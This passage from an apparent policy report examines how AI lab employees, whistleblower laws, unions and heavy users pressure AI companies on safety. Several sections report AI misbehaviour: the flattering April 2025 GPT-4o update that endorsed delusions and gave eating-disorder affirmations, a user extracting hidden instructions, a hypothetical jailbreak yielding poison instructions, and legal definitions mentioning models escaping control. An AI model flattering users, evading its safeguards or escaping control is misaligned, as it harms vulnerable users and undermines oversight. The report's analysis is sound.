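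Olson's reasoning implies that no company will slow down alone, so the executives want an outside authority to bind all the companies. If the executives are right, staff who persuaded a single company to slow down would achieve little, and it makes sense to write to the government instead. But a company can contain its own tests properly and protect employees who talk to evaluators without a treaty, and the statement mentions neither.

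The 2026 statement is poor evidence of what employees would demand from their employers, because it asked companies for nothing. It had about a hundred times as many signatures as the 2024 letter, which asked companies for four concessions and had 13. Staff had probably become more worried in those two years, but a mild request that the boss supports is also much easier to sign.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party that a firm would have to win over separately from its regulator. A group whose most prominent members run the firms cannot be that third party, however sincere those members are. It may still be good at getting a government's attention, which is what the signatories were trying to do.

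### From open letters to resignations

AI companies were also lobbying that summer for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Microsoft organised a letter defending them, dated 24 July, which 235 companies signed. Willison notes that OpenAI signed it later. A company can consistently support both letters, but pacing is harder to enforce when the models are already on thousands of other people's computers.

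*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. This promise was more concrete than anything the staff statement had asked of companies. But the statement was only one source of pressure. Congressman Greg Casar had written to OpenAI about the breach in August, and in a second letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) he called its answer "insufficient" because it had not released the logs he wanted.

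NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to an Anthropic researcher's decision to resign. The researcher gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading, and lawmakers and others outside the field took notice.

A warning from an employee who resigns is easy to believe because resigning means giving up a good deal. Someone who has left can also speak more bluntly than a statement that more than a thousand people must agree to sign. But they can't resign again when a new danger appears. They also lose access to unreleased models, test results and the discussions in which colleagues decide whether a model is ready, so what they know soon goes out of date.

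Kokotajlo has remained influential since leaving OpenAI, partly through *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote about how AI might develop. He can still argue about where the technology is going, but he can no longer check internal test reports to see whether OpenAI has fixed a particular fault. Resignations may also change the company if the most worried employees leave first. By contrast, a pilot who thinks a procedure is dangerous can stay in her job while her union argues about it.

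### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The company said an internal investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

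The researchers gave a different account in posts on X and in a letter to the company's safety leadership.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | Technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody said what he had done wrong |
| **Balesni** | Work with other companies on keeping AI possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
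| **Wang** | AI safety, including early work on the idea of "pacing" | Accessing an executive's email | She had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with their letter's recommendations to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and let its own safety staff talk openly with outsiders. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," an unnamed research leader wrote in a memo the company released.

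The public evidence does not settle who is right. Wang's case most resembles an ordinary dismissal, because many companies would fire someone for reading an executive's email without permission. In her reply, as NPR reports it, she explains why she still had access but does not say whether she used it. Korbak's case is more troubling. OpenAI had brought METR in and made him its technical contact, so he needed to know exactly what he could discuss. He says the company gave him its reason only verbally and without examples.

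OpenAI may have good evidence but be unable to publish it without exposing the same sensitive information. Even so, the lack of detail is likely to affect remaining employees. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. Wang warned of this, and it could happen even if all three dismissals were justified.

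In an airline's reporting programme, a union representative and an FAA inspector review the evidence about a pilot's mistake and take part in the decision. OpenAI investigated its own employees and judged the result itself. The same problem arose in January 2026, when the company fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

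Balesni fears that OpenAI will use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

### Whom California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, though others may have done so since.

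What an employee may report depends on her job, but any employee is protected when she tells the authorities about a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53. That law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so an employee can report her company for breaking its plan. She can also report it for making false statements about those risks or failing to tell the state about a serious incident.

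Only a "covered employee" has protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. This means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most safety staff, but a court could read it more narrowly. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of three ways:

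- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is very high. Under LawAI's reading, neither a risk of 49 deaths nor hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents would qualify. An employee also has to estimate the scale of a disaster that has not happened, which might discourage her from reporting the risk.

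An employee who qualifies for protection has an advantage in court. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, she must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues. The threat of a private lawsuit matters more than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 and negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue.

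The law would probably not have helped Korbak and Balesni much. Both worked on safety and may well have been covered employees, but the law protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague who can deal with the problem. METR is none of these, even though OpenAI had invited it in. The law does not expressly protect posts on X either. A lawyer could still argue that OpenAI fired the two for concerns they had raised internally, if those concerns met the law's other conditions.

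Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers weakened the bill before the governor signed it, for instance by dropping any mention of outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety plans. Two months later the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, could not recall key details of the last-minute changes to its whistleblower provisions.

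### European rules and the federal bill

A 2019 European Union directive protects employees and contractors who report certain breaches of EU law. It also protects people who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously.

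Unlike SB 53, European law also protects the whistleblower's relatives. LawAI thinks this would matter around San Francisco, where spouses often both work in AI and one could face retaliation for what the other reports. But American employees can't count on this protection. An engineer in California could probably send a report through the European tool, but would struggle to use European law to get her job back.

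US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It went to a committee, and BillTrack50 lists no further action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by late August.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill would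 not protect anyone who went to the press or to METR. AIWI, which works to protect AI whistleblowers, wants it to cover public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

Suppose a company cuts its safety testing of a new model from six weeks to one. No law sets a minimum, so the cut appears lawful. An engineer on the product team believes the model could help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers and kill ten patients. She tells a government official and loses her job.

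SB 53 would probably not protect her. She is not on the safety team, ten deaths are too few to meet the law's threshold, and a human criminal would be directing the attack. That would change if the company's published plan had promised six weeks of testing, because she could then report the broken promise as a violation of the law. The law therefore gives companies an incentive to promise less in their published plans.

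In Europe, the directive would cover her case only if the cut, though apparently lawful, broke the rules or defeated their purpose. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a week of testing might not be enough to do that. The federal bill would suit her best, because she would need only a reasonable belief that the company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

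| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Yes | Yes | No, as of August 2026 |
| **Protects contractors** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Protects reports of a lawful but dangerous practice** | Only from certain staff, about catastrophic risks | Only if the practice defeats the purpose of the rules | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| **Protects going public** | Not expressly | As a last resort or in an emergency | No |

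The federal bill's standard is less radical than it may sound to an AI company. New York already protects private-sector workers who report a serious danger, even if they don't identify a broken law and the danger is to only one person. Sayidali and colleagues observe that federal law has also used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades to protect government employees.

### Shares, secrets and a right to an answer

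Unlike pilots, AI researchers would not be the first to die from their mistakes at work, although they might suffer along with everyone else if a model caused a catastrophe. Their personal risk is mostly financial, since many own shares in the company they might have to criticise.

Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares and expects a public warning to cut the company's value by 5 per cent. Speaking up would cost her $100,000, even if she kept her job. She thinks that staying silent would leave a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would halve the shares' value, an expected loss of only $20,000 (0.02 × $1 million). Most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, so her shares give her much less reason to prevent it than the public has.

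Owning shares does not always keep employees quiet. An employee who has already sold some may be rich enough to lose her job without much hardship, and Kokotajlo was willing to lose nearly $2 million. But shares may influence what employees ask for. A demand that their own employer slow down alone threatens the value of their shares more than a rule that slows every company equally. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that could make such a rule possible.

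These employees' knowledge is harder to get from anyone else. A nurse's complaint about a sepsis alert can be checked against her hospital's records, but sometimes only a company's staff know that an unreleased model exists. Even they may miss a great deal. Rep. Casar's office (2026) concluded from the companies' disclosures that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion at Hugging Face until days after it happened. Casar later wrote that OpenAI's answers revealed "improper sandboxing", meaning that it had not properly sealed off its tests. Staff could not have reported an attack that nobody had noticed, but they might have reported weaknesses in the test environment beforehand, and a near-miss report of that kind would have been more useful than an open letter about the future of AI.

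Employees have little power to make a company respond to their warnings. OpenAI has now broken up three internal safety teams, most recently the one that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. A company may have good reasons to reorganise, but management can end a safety team's influence by dissolving it.

SB 53 gives covered employees at large developers a modest right to a response. If one of them reports a danger through the anonymous internal channel, the company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports with its directors and senior officers at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone she has accused. She cannot make the company act on her report, and managers decide what to do without a colleague, union representative or regulator taking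 part.

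## Union organising at AI companies

Employees who report a danger at an AI company usually have no say in how the company responds. A recognised union, which the employer must bargain with, could try to win them a say. Workers at Google DeepMind in London are trying to form the first recognised union at a frontier AI company, and in early December 2026 they were waiting for a ballot. Their main complaint is about military contracts, which British law may not require Google to discuss with them.

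### The drive at Google DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI it built. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that the board met once, in 2015. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone operations. Google gave up the contract and published a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

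Google removed that promise from its website in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although more than 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) then polled its members at DeepMind, and 98 per cent of those voting backed a request for recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The poll left out staff who had not joined the union, so it is weak evidence of what most employees want.

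The organisers want Google to stop the American and Israeli armed forces from using its AI, and to restore the 2018 promise. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. Most of these demands concern who uses the models, not faults that staff have seen in them, but the two can overlap. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who supported the union drive, resigned because she thought the military contracts did not require enough human oversight of systems that can select and kill people within seconds.

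Google declined in May to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, but offered to meet them through Acas, a public conciliation service. Reuters reported that this opened an extendable period of 20 working days for talks. After the talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. A CWU official complained that Google had left the talks to its personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides.

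The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application in which the same unions named Google UK. The application evidently did not lead to recognition, because Google said in May 2026 that it recognised no union at DeepMind or Google UK.

Reports differ on the size of the bargaining unit, the group of staff the unions would negotiate for. Nolan puts it at around 1,000 people, Computer Weekly at 1,000 or more, and Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, at 1,200. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 and says they work in "product-focused roles". The office may have grown, or the highest figure may include people outside those roles. If the unit excludes researchers who don't work on products, the unions would not represent some of the people who know most about unreleased models.

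Disputes over who belongs in the bargaining unit can also delay a vote. The CWU's technology branch has been seeking recognition for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia. The two sides could not agree on how to treat managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October just to settle the unit's scope, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

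Steinhorn reports that the unions at DeepMind will win if more people vote yes than no. Previously, at least 40 per cent of everyone in the unit also had to vote yes, which meant 480 votes in a unit of 1,200. The organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote and that most of those voters will support them. That could mean as few as 301 votes in favour out of 601, which would now be enough to win, but a union with the active support of a quarter of the staff would have trouble threatening a strike.

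As of 1 December the vote had not taken place, and the organisers had said only that they expected it within months. Google's British staff may soon have another union to choose from. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let the union Prospect recruit there under a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

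A union at one company can't stop a rival from taking the work. After Google gave up Project Maven, the data company Palantir took it over. Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to deal with this problem in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept its terms. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The employees then published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own companies to refuse as well.

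The letter argued that the Pentagon could play the companies off against each other only while staff at each one did not know where the others stood. A manager at Google might privately dislike the terms but accept them, believing that OpenAI was about to do the same. Lovely counted nearly 1,000 signatories at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI.

Both companies later made deals with the Pentagon anyway. The government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products, so the companies could see what might happen to them if they refused. The signatories had shown that they agreed with one another, but they had not committed to doing anything if their employers ignored them. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July by employees of different AI companies, did not commit anyone to act either.

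A union covering several companies could in principle make a joint threat. Airline pilots' unions do something like this when they campaign together for two-pilot crews. But British and American law both tie union recognition to a particular employer, so AI staff would have to win it company by company before they could coordinate their demands.

### What a British union could bargain over

When a British employer has been forced to recognise a union, its legal duty to bargain covers only pay, hours and holidays. If the two sides cannot agree on how to negotiate, the Central Arbitration Committee can impose a procedure that requires them to meet and discuss a claim but doesn't require the employer to accept it.

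DeepMind relies on this limit. In May a spokesperson said the company had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The staff mainly wanted to talk about weapons, but the company's wording matched the statute. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind now argues they may negotiate over pay, hours and holiday but not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

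DeepMind is right about what the law can force it to discuss, but employers and unions can agree to discuss more, and many do. The organisers would therefore have to use their influence first to get ethics onto the agenda and then again to win any concessions on it.

A union at DeepMind might ask for a right to refuse work on a model that staff think unsafe. DeepMind could decline to discuss the demand because it is not about pay, hours or holidays. The union could try to tie it to pay, for instance by asking that nobody lose a bonus for refusing. That might get a small part of the demand into the talks, but DeepMind could still reassign or dismiss the person who refused.

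The union could also threaten to strike. British law protects strikers only if they have voted in a proper ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as their terms of employment or how work is shared out. A strike for a right to refuse certain work would have a fair chance of qualifying for this protection. A strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract would be much riskier, because a court could regard it as political.

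Employees in Britain already have a narrow right of this kind without a union. An employer may not dismiss someone for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves or other people from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that these other people could include members of the public, in a case brought by a chef, Masiak, who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. An AI researcher could make the same argument about a model about to go on sale, but would find it hard to show that a model still in training posed an imminent danger.

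### What American law would protect

Most frontier AI companies are American, and few of their staff belong to unions. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7 per cent of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs are unionised, compared with about 10 per cent in other fields. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) suggests that AI and anger over immigration enforcement are giving tech workers new reasons to unionise.

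The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives American workers some protection even without a union. It covers "concerted activity", in which employees act together, or one acts for others, to improve their working conditions. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven men who had been fired after walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop, although they had no union and had made no formal demand first.

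Suppose ten researchers in California jointly refuse to keep training a model because they think its safety tests are inadequate. They are plainly acting together, but it is doubtful that they are trying to improve their own working conditions, because the people at risk are mostly members of the public. In a 2004 case, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, denied protection to nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. It decided that the nurses were concerned about the residents' welfare and not their own working conditions.

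The researchers would have stronger legal protection if they could point to something that affected them, such as exhausting hours before a release or the risk of being blamed for an accident. The law therefore gives workers a reason to combine a public danger with a workplace grievance. Outsiders found it harder to believe the safety claims of pilots and nurses who did this.

The researchers' legal protection also depends on how they refuse. American labour law generally does not protect partial strikes, in which employees stay at work and draw their pay but choose which tasks to do. Refusing to work on one model while continuing to work on others could count as a partial strike, so the ten might be better protected if they walked out altogether. The company could then permanently replace them, although it could not fire them for striking.

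A recognised union could try to get the right to refuse written into its contract. American employers must bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", a broader list than the British one. An employer can decline to discuss anything outside these mandatory subjects of bargaining, and a union may not hold up the whole contract over such an issue. The Supreme Court has excluded some basic business decisions, such as closing part of a company, from the list, though the employer must still bargain over how they affect staff.

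Whether the company had to bargain over the demand would probably depend on its wording. A clause barring the company from releasing a model without the union's consent would look like control over the business, but one barring it from disciplining anyone who declined to work on a model that had failed an agreed safety test would look more like an ordinary rule about discipline, which is a mandatory subject of bargaining. The company would have to negotiate over the second clause but could still reject it.

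If the union won such a clause, a single employee could rely on it. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of James Brown, a Detroit refuse-truck driver fired for refusing to drive a truck he believed had faulty brakes. His union's contract said drivers need not take out unsafe vehicles. The Court held that a worker who reasonably and honestly invokes a right in a collective contract is engaged in concerted activity, even if he acts alone and does not mention the contract. An AI clause would need to name the test for safety, because a model's behaviour is harder to test than a truck's brakes.

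The Act excludes supervisors, so some of the people who know most about a model's dangers could not use the clause. Supervisors are people with authority to do things like hire, discipline or assign other employees using their own judgement, and a senior researcher who runs a team may well be one. British law has no such general exclusion. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026), for example, concerns a union's application to represent a group that included security supervisors.

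American courts also exclude managers, meaning employees who make or carry out company policy with real discretion. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively decided what the university taught and whom it admitted. If a union won safety staff real power over whether to release a model, the company could similarly argue that they had become managers and that it no longer had to bargain with them.

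The American rule on dangerous work is probably the least useful one for employees of AI companies, though it sounds the most useful. Under a 1947 law, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike, so a no-strike clause in their contract does not forbid the stoppage. But the Supreme Court has required objective evidence of the danger, and the law covers only conditions at the employees' own place of work. It therefore does not protect a researcher who works in a safe office but fears that a model will help someone make a weapon.

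### Leverage without a recognised union

These legal limits may matter less to AI researchers than to other workers. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in November 2026 that researchers with scarce skills have leverage over AI companies whether or not anyone formally recognises their union. If a company refuses to discuss a subject with a union, its best people can still leave.

Events at DeepMind partly support this. Employees told Steinhorn that its managers worry a lot about losing researchers and have made no layoffs in years. When Liguori resigned, she published her employment contract, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life. The company is now considering changing such clauses for existing staff, which is the most concrete concession linked to the campaign so far. It began considering this before recognising any union, but Liguori's resignation and the bad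 publicity seem to have mattered more than any threat from the researchers who stayed.

Google's overall record is less encouraging. Protest ended the company's part in Project Maven in 2018, but in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2026 two large staff letters failed to stop its Pentagon deal. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position. Having scarce skills did not protect the air traffic controllers who struck in 1981 from being fired, though their strike was illegal and their employer was the federal government.

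A refusal to work on a model is effective only if enough people join it. Suppose 200 researchers would each refuse if at least 100 colleagues did the same. If none of them knows how the others feel, all 200 will keep working. A trusted person could solve this without a recognised union by collecting conditional promises in secret and announcing them only once enough people had made them. A union adds money, legal advice and elected representatives, and it lasts beyond the first dispute.

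DeepMind's organisers have considered "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve Gemini much but keep making minor updates so that managers would not notice. Lovely reports this as a sign of growing boldness. The tactic seems a poor way to improve safety, since a company cannot respond to its staff's reasons for refusing work if it does not know they are refusing. It would also damage the trust that confidential reporting depends on, and US labour law would probably not protect staff who took part.

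An open refusal may be less dangerous than it sounds. A commenter in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, guesses that a company would usually sideline such a person rather than create "a safety martyr" by firing them. The OpenAI dismissals in October will have made some researchers less sure of this. Being sidelined is also a penalty, because the researcher loses influence and access to information.

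### Whether organised staff would choose caution

This leverage helps safety only if staff want to use it for that, and some people who worry about AI doubt they would. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that workers may care no more about safety than their managers do. The objection is serious. Executives as well as employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and at each company counted, fewer than one in ten employees signed on the first day. A union has to follow its majority, and no published survey shows what the majority at a frontier company wants.

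Unions have more often fought over dangers to their own members than over dangers to outsiders. In another discussion on that forum, *Unions for AI safety?*, one contributor notes that workers seldom take action over problems such as air pollution. Coal miners' unions in the United States have opposed climate rules that threatened mines, and AI staff could likewise oppose a pause that threatened their jobs. Another contributor's comment that they could think of no union that had pushed its employer to go faster is therefore too comforting. DeepMind's organisers are a partial counterexample, since the people they worry about are mostly in other countries and they have asked for nothing that would make them richer.

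Another reason for doubt is that many employees will receive shares only if they stay, and a contributor to *What if AI safety employees unionised* struggles to imagine large numbers of them giving these up. This is a stronger argument against resigning than against bargaining. A researcher due $3 million in shares over the next three years would lose them all by resigning. If her contract protected her from dismissal for refusing unsafe work, she could refuse and keep the shares. She would still have a financial reason to vote against anything that slowed the whole company down, so a union might win protection for individual objectors more easily than a slower release schedule.

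A contributor to *Unions for AI safety?* warns that companies may also stop hiring safety-minded applicants if managers come to see them as people who will slow the company down. American law forbids employers to reject applicants for supporting a union, but generally not for thinking AI is dangerous. Worried staff may also move to a rival they consider more careful, which leaves fewer potential union members behind. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff at Anthropic trust their chief executive too much to organise, although a few there are interested.

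AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of the research, which steadily strengthens the objection that workers there are losing their leverage. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that AI has already eroded the power tech workers had a few years ago. Lovely expects AI researchers to lose their leverage completely once AI can do their jobs and urges them to use it while they have it, and DeepMind's organisers agree about the timing.

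Liguori thinks that companies could not withstand a strike because systems like Gemini need constant maintenance. That was probably truer a year or two ago. DeepMind has about a dozen other offices, and staff there could keep much of the work going with the help of AI agents. For a while, automation may make the people who still direct those agents harder to replace, but there would be few of them, and many would probably count as supervisors or managers under American law.

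If safety researchers went on strike while the people who train the model kept working, the company might release it with less testing. The staff who could delay a dangerous model are those who build it and run the computers it trains on. A union that wanted to use a strike for safety would have to persuade them to join, and they may be the employees least worried about safety.

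## Heavy users of AI as a source of safety pressure

Heavy users put pressure on AI companies from outside. In April 2025, users' complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw, within days, an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o later that year, other users campaigned to keep it, although the company considered some people's emotional reliance on it unhealthy.

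### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had trained the model partly on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

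Users soon posted examples that went well beyond excessive praise. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

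Users helped cause this failure as well as end it, because their ratings pushed the model towards flattery and the users in the trial approved of the result. A person rating a single answer may enjoy a compliment, but someone who talks to the model every day can see that it now praises everything. Complaints from regular users may therefore reveal faults that do not show up in ratings.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. The company's published rules already discouraged flattery, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025), so the complaints were harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

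### How users find faults together

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied how users detect and investigate harmful software while using it. Typically someone notices a problem and draws attention to it, others suggest and test explanations, and sometimes the company remedies it.

A researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only Madland. Other users tried their own pictures and posted evidence for and against racial bias. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but people were using it in ways its team had not anticipated. Another team spent months reducing racial and gender bias in software that captions images, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

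Developers may not share users' backgrounds or be able to predict how people will use a product, so they can miss faults that users notice. But Shen and colleagues chose cases in which users had noticed something worth investigating, so the cases show what users can find but not how often their suspicions are wrong.

Users also have trouble identifying causes. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the flattering version of GPT-4o into revealing its hidden instructions. He compared them with the instructions used after the rollback and found changes that could have encouraged flattery. OpenAI, which could also examine the model's training, traced the problem mainly to the training.

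### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought it back as an option within days.

Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. Lai concludes that the forced switch helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. That is plausible, but the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people already inclined to protest may have been more likely to say that OpenAI had forced them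 to switch.

The second campaign failed to stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement on 29 January, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that complaints the previous August had led it to improve the personality of newer models. Even 0.1 per cent could be several hundred thousand people, since FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week. Users planned street protests, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and a petition called *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* collected at least 1,196 signatures.

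Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the main demands in the 27,560 posts that contained any. A post could contain more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI should explain its changes and take responsibility for them** | 46% |
| **Restore or keep access to GPT-4o** | 42% |
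| **Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, including safety measures** | 21% |
| **Let users choose their model** | 20% |
| **Give fair notice and an adequate replacement** | 12% |
| **Preserve the model or let people run it independently** | 4% |

These shares are rough because Wu used a smaller version of GPT-4o to classify the posts and had not yet checked its classification of demands against human readers' classifications.

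Most of the demands are compatible with safety, and two weeks was short notice for people who had built their work around the model. The third demand is the most troubling. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch from the user's chosen model to another when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. The company presented this as a safety improvement, but many campaigners wanted it stopped.

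*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The warning deserves attention, but it can also be used to dismiss any complaint, because users who defend the model strongly appear more attached to it. Some users had ordinary reasons to object. One told OpenAI that losing GPT-4o without notice had hurt their creative business. Others said the model had relieved their depression, and they may have been right about themselves, but they could not know whether it was harming other users.

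*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) reports that some campaigners were still asking OpenAI in October 2026 to release GPT-4o's weights, the trained numbers that would let them run the model themselves. A release would protect them from another retirement, but it would also rule out a rollback like the one in April 2025, because nobody could withdraw a faulty model from thousands of private computers.

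### A common form for reporting flaws

A post on social media can spread a dangerous trick without reaching the company that could fix it. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a way to pass reports to every affected developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting system that puts much of this into practice.

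Suppose a researcher finds wording that gets four companies' chatbots to explain how to make a poison. Her tests may break the companies' terms of use, so they could close her accounts or sue her. Under a legal safe harbour, the companies would promise not to do either if she followed agreed rules, much as the FAA waives penalties for pilots who report honest mistakes. She must also find the right reporting channel at each company and fill in four different forms, because developers show little sign of sharing reports with competitors.

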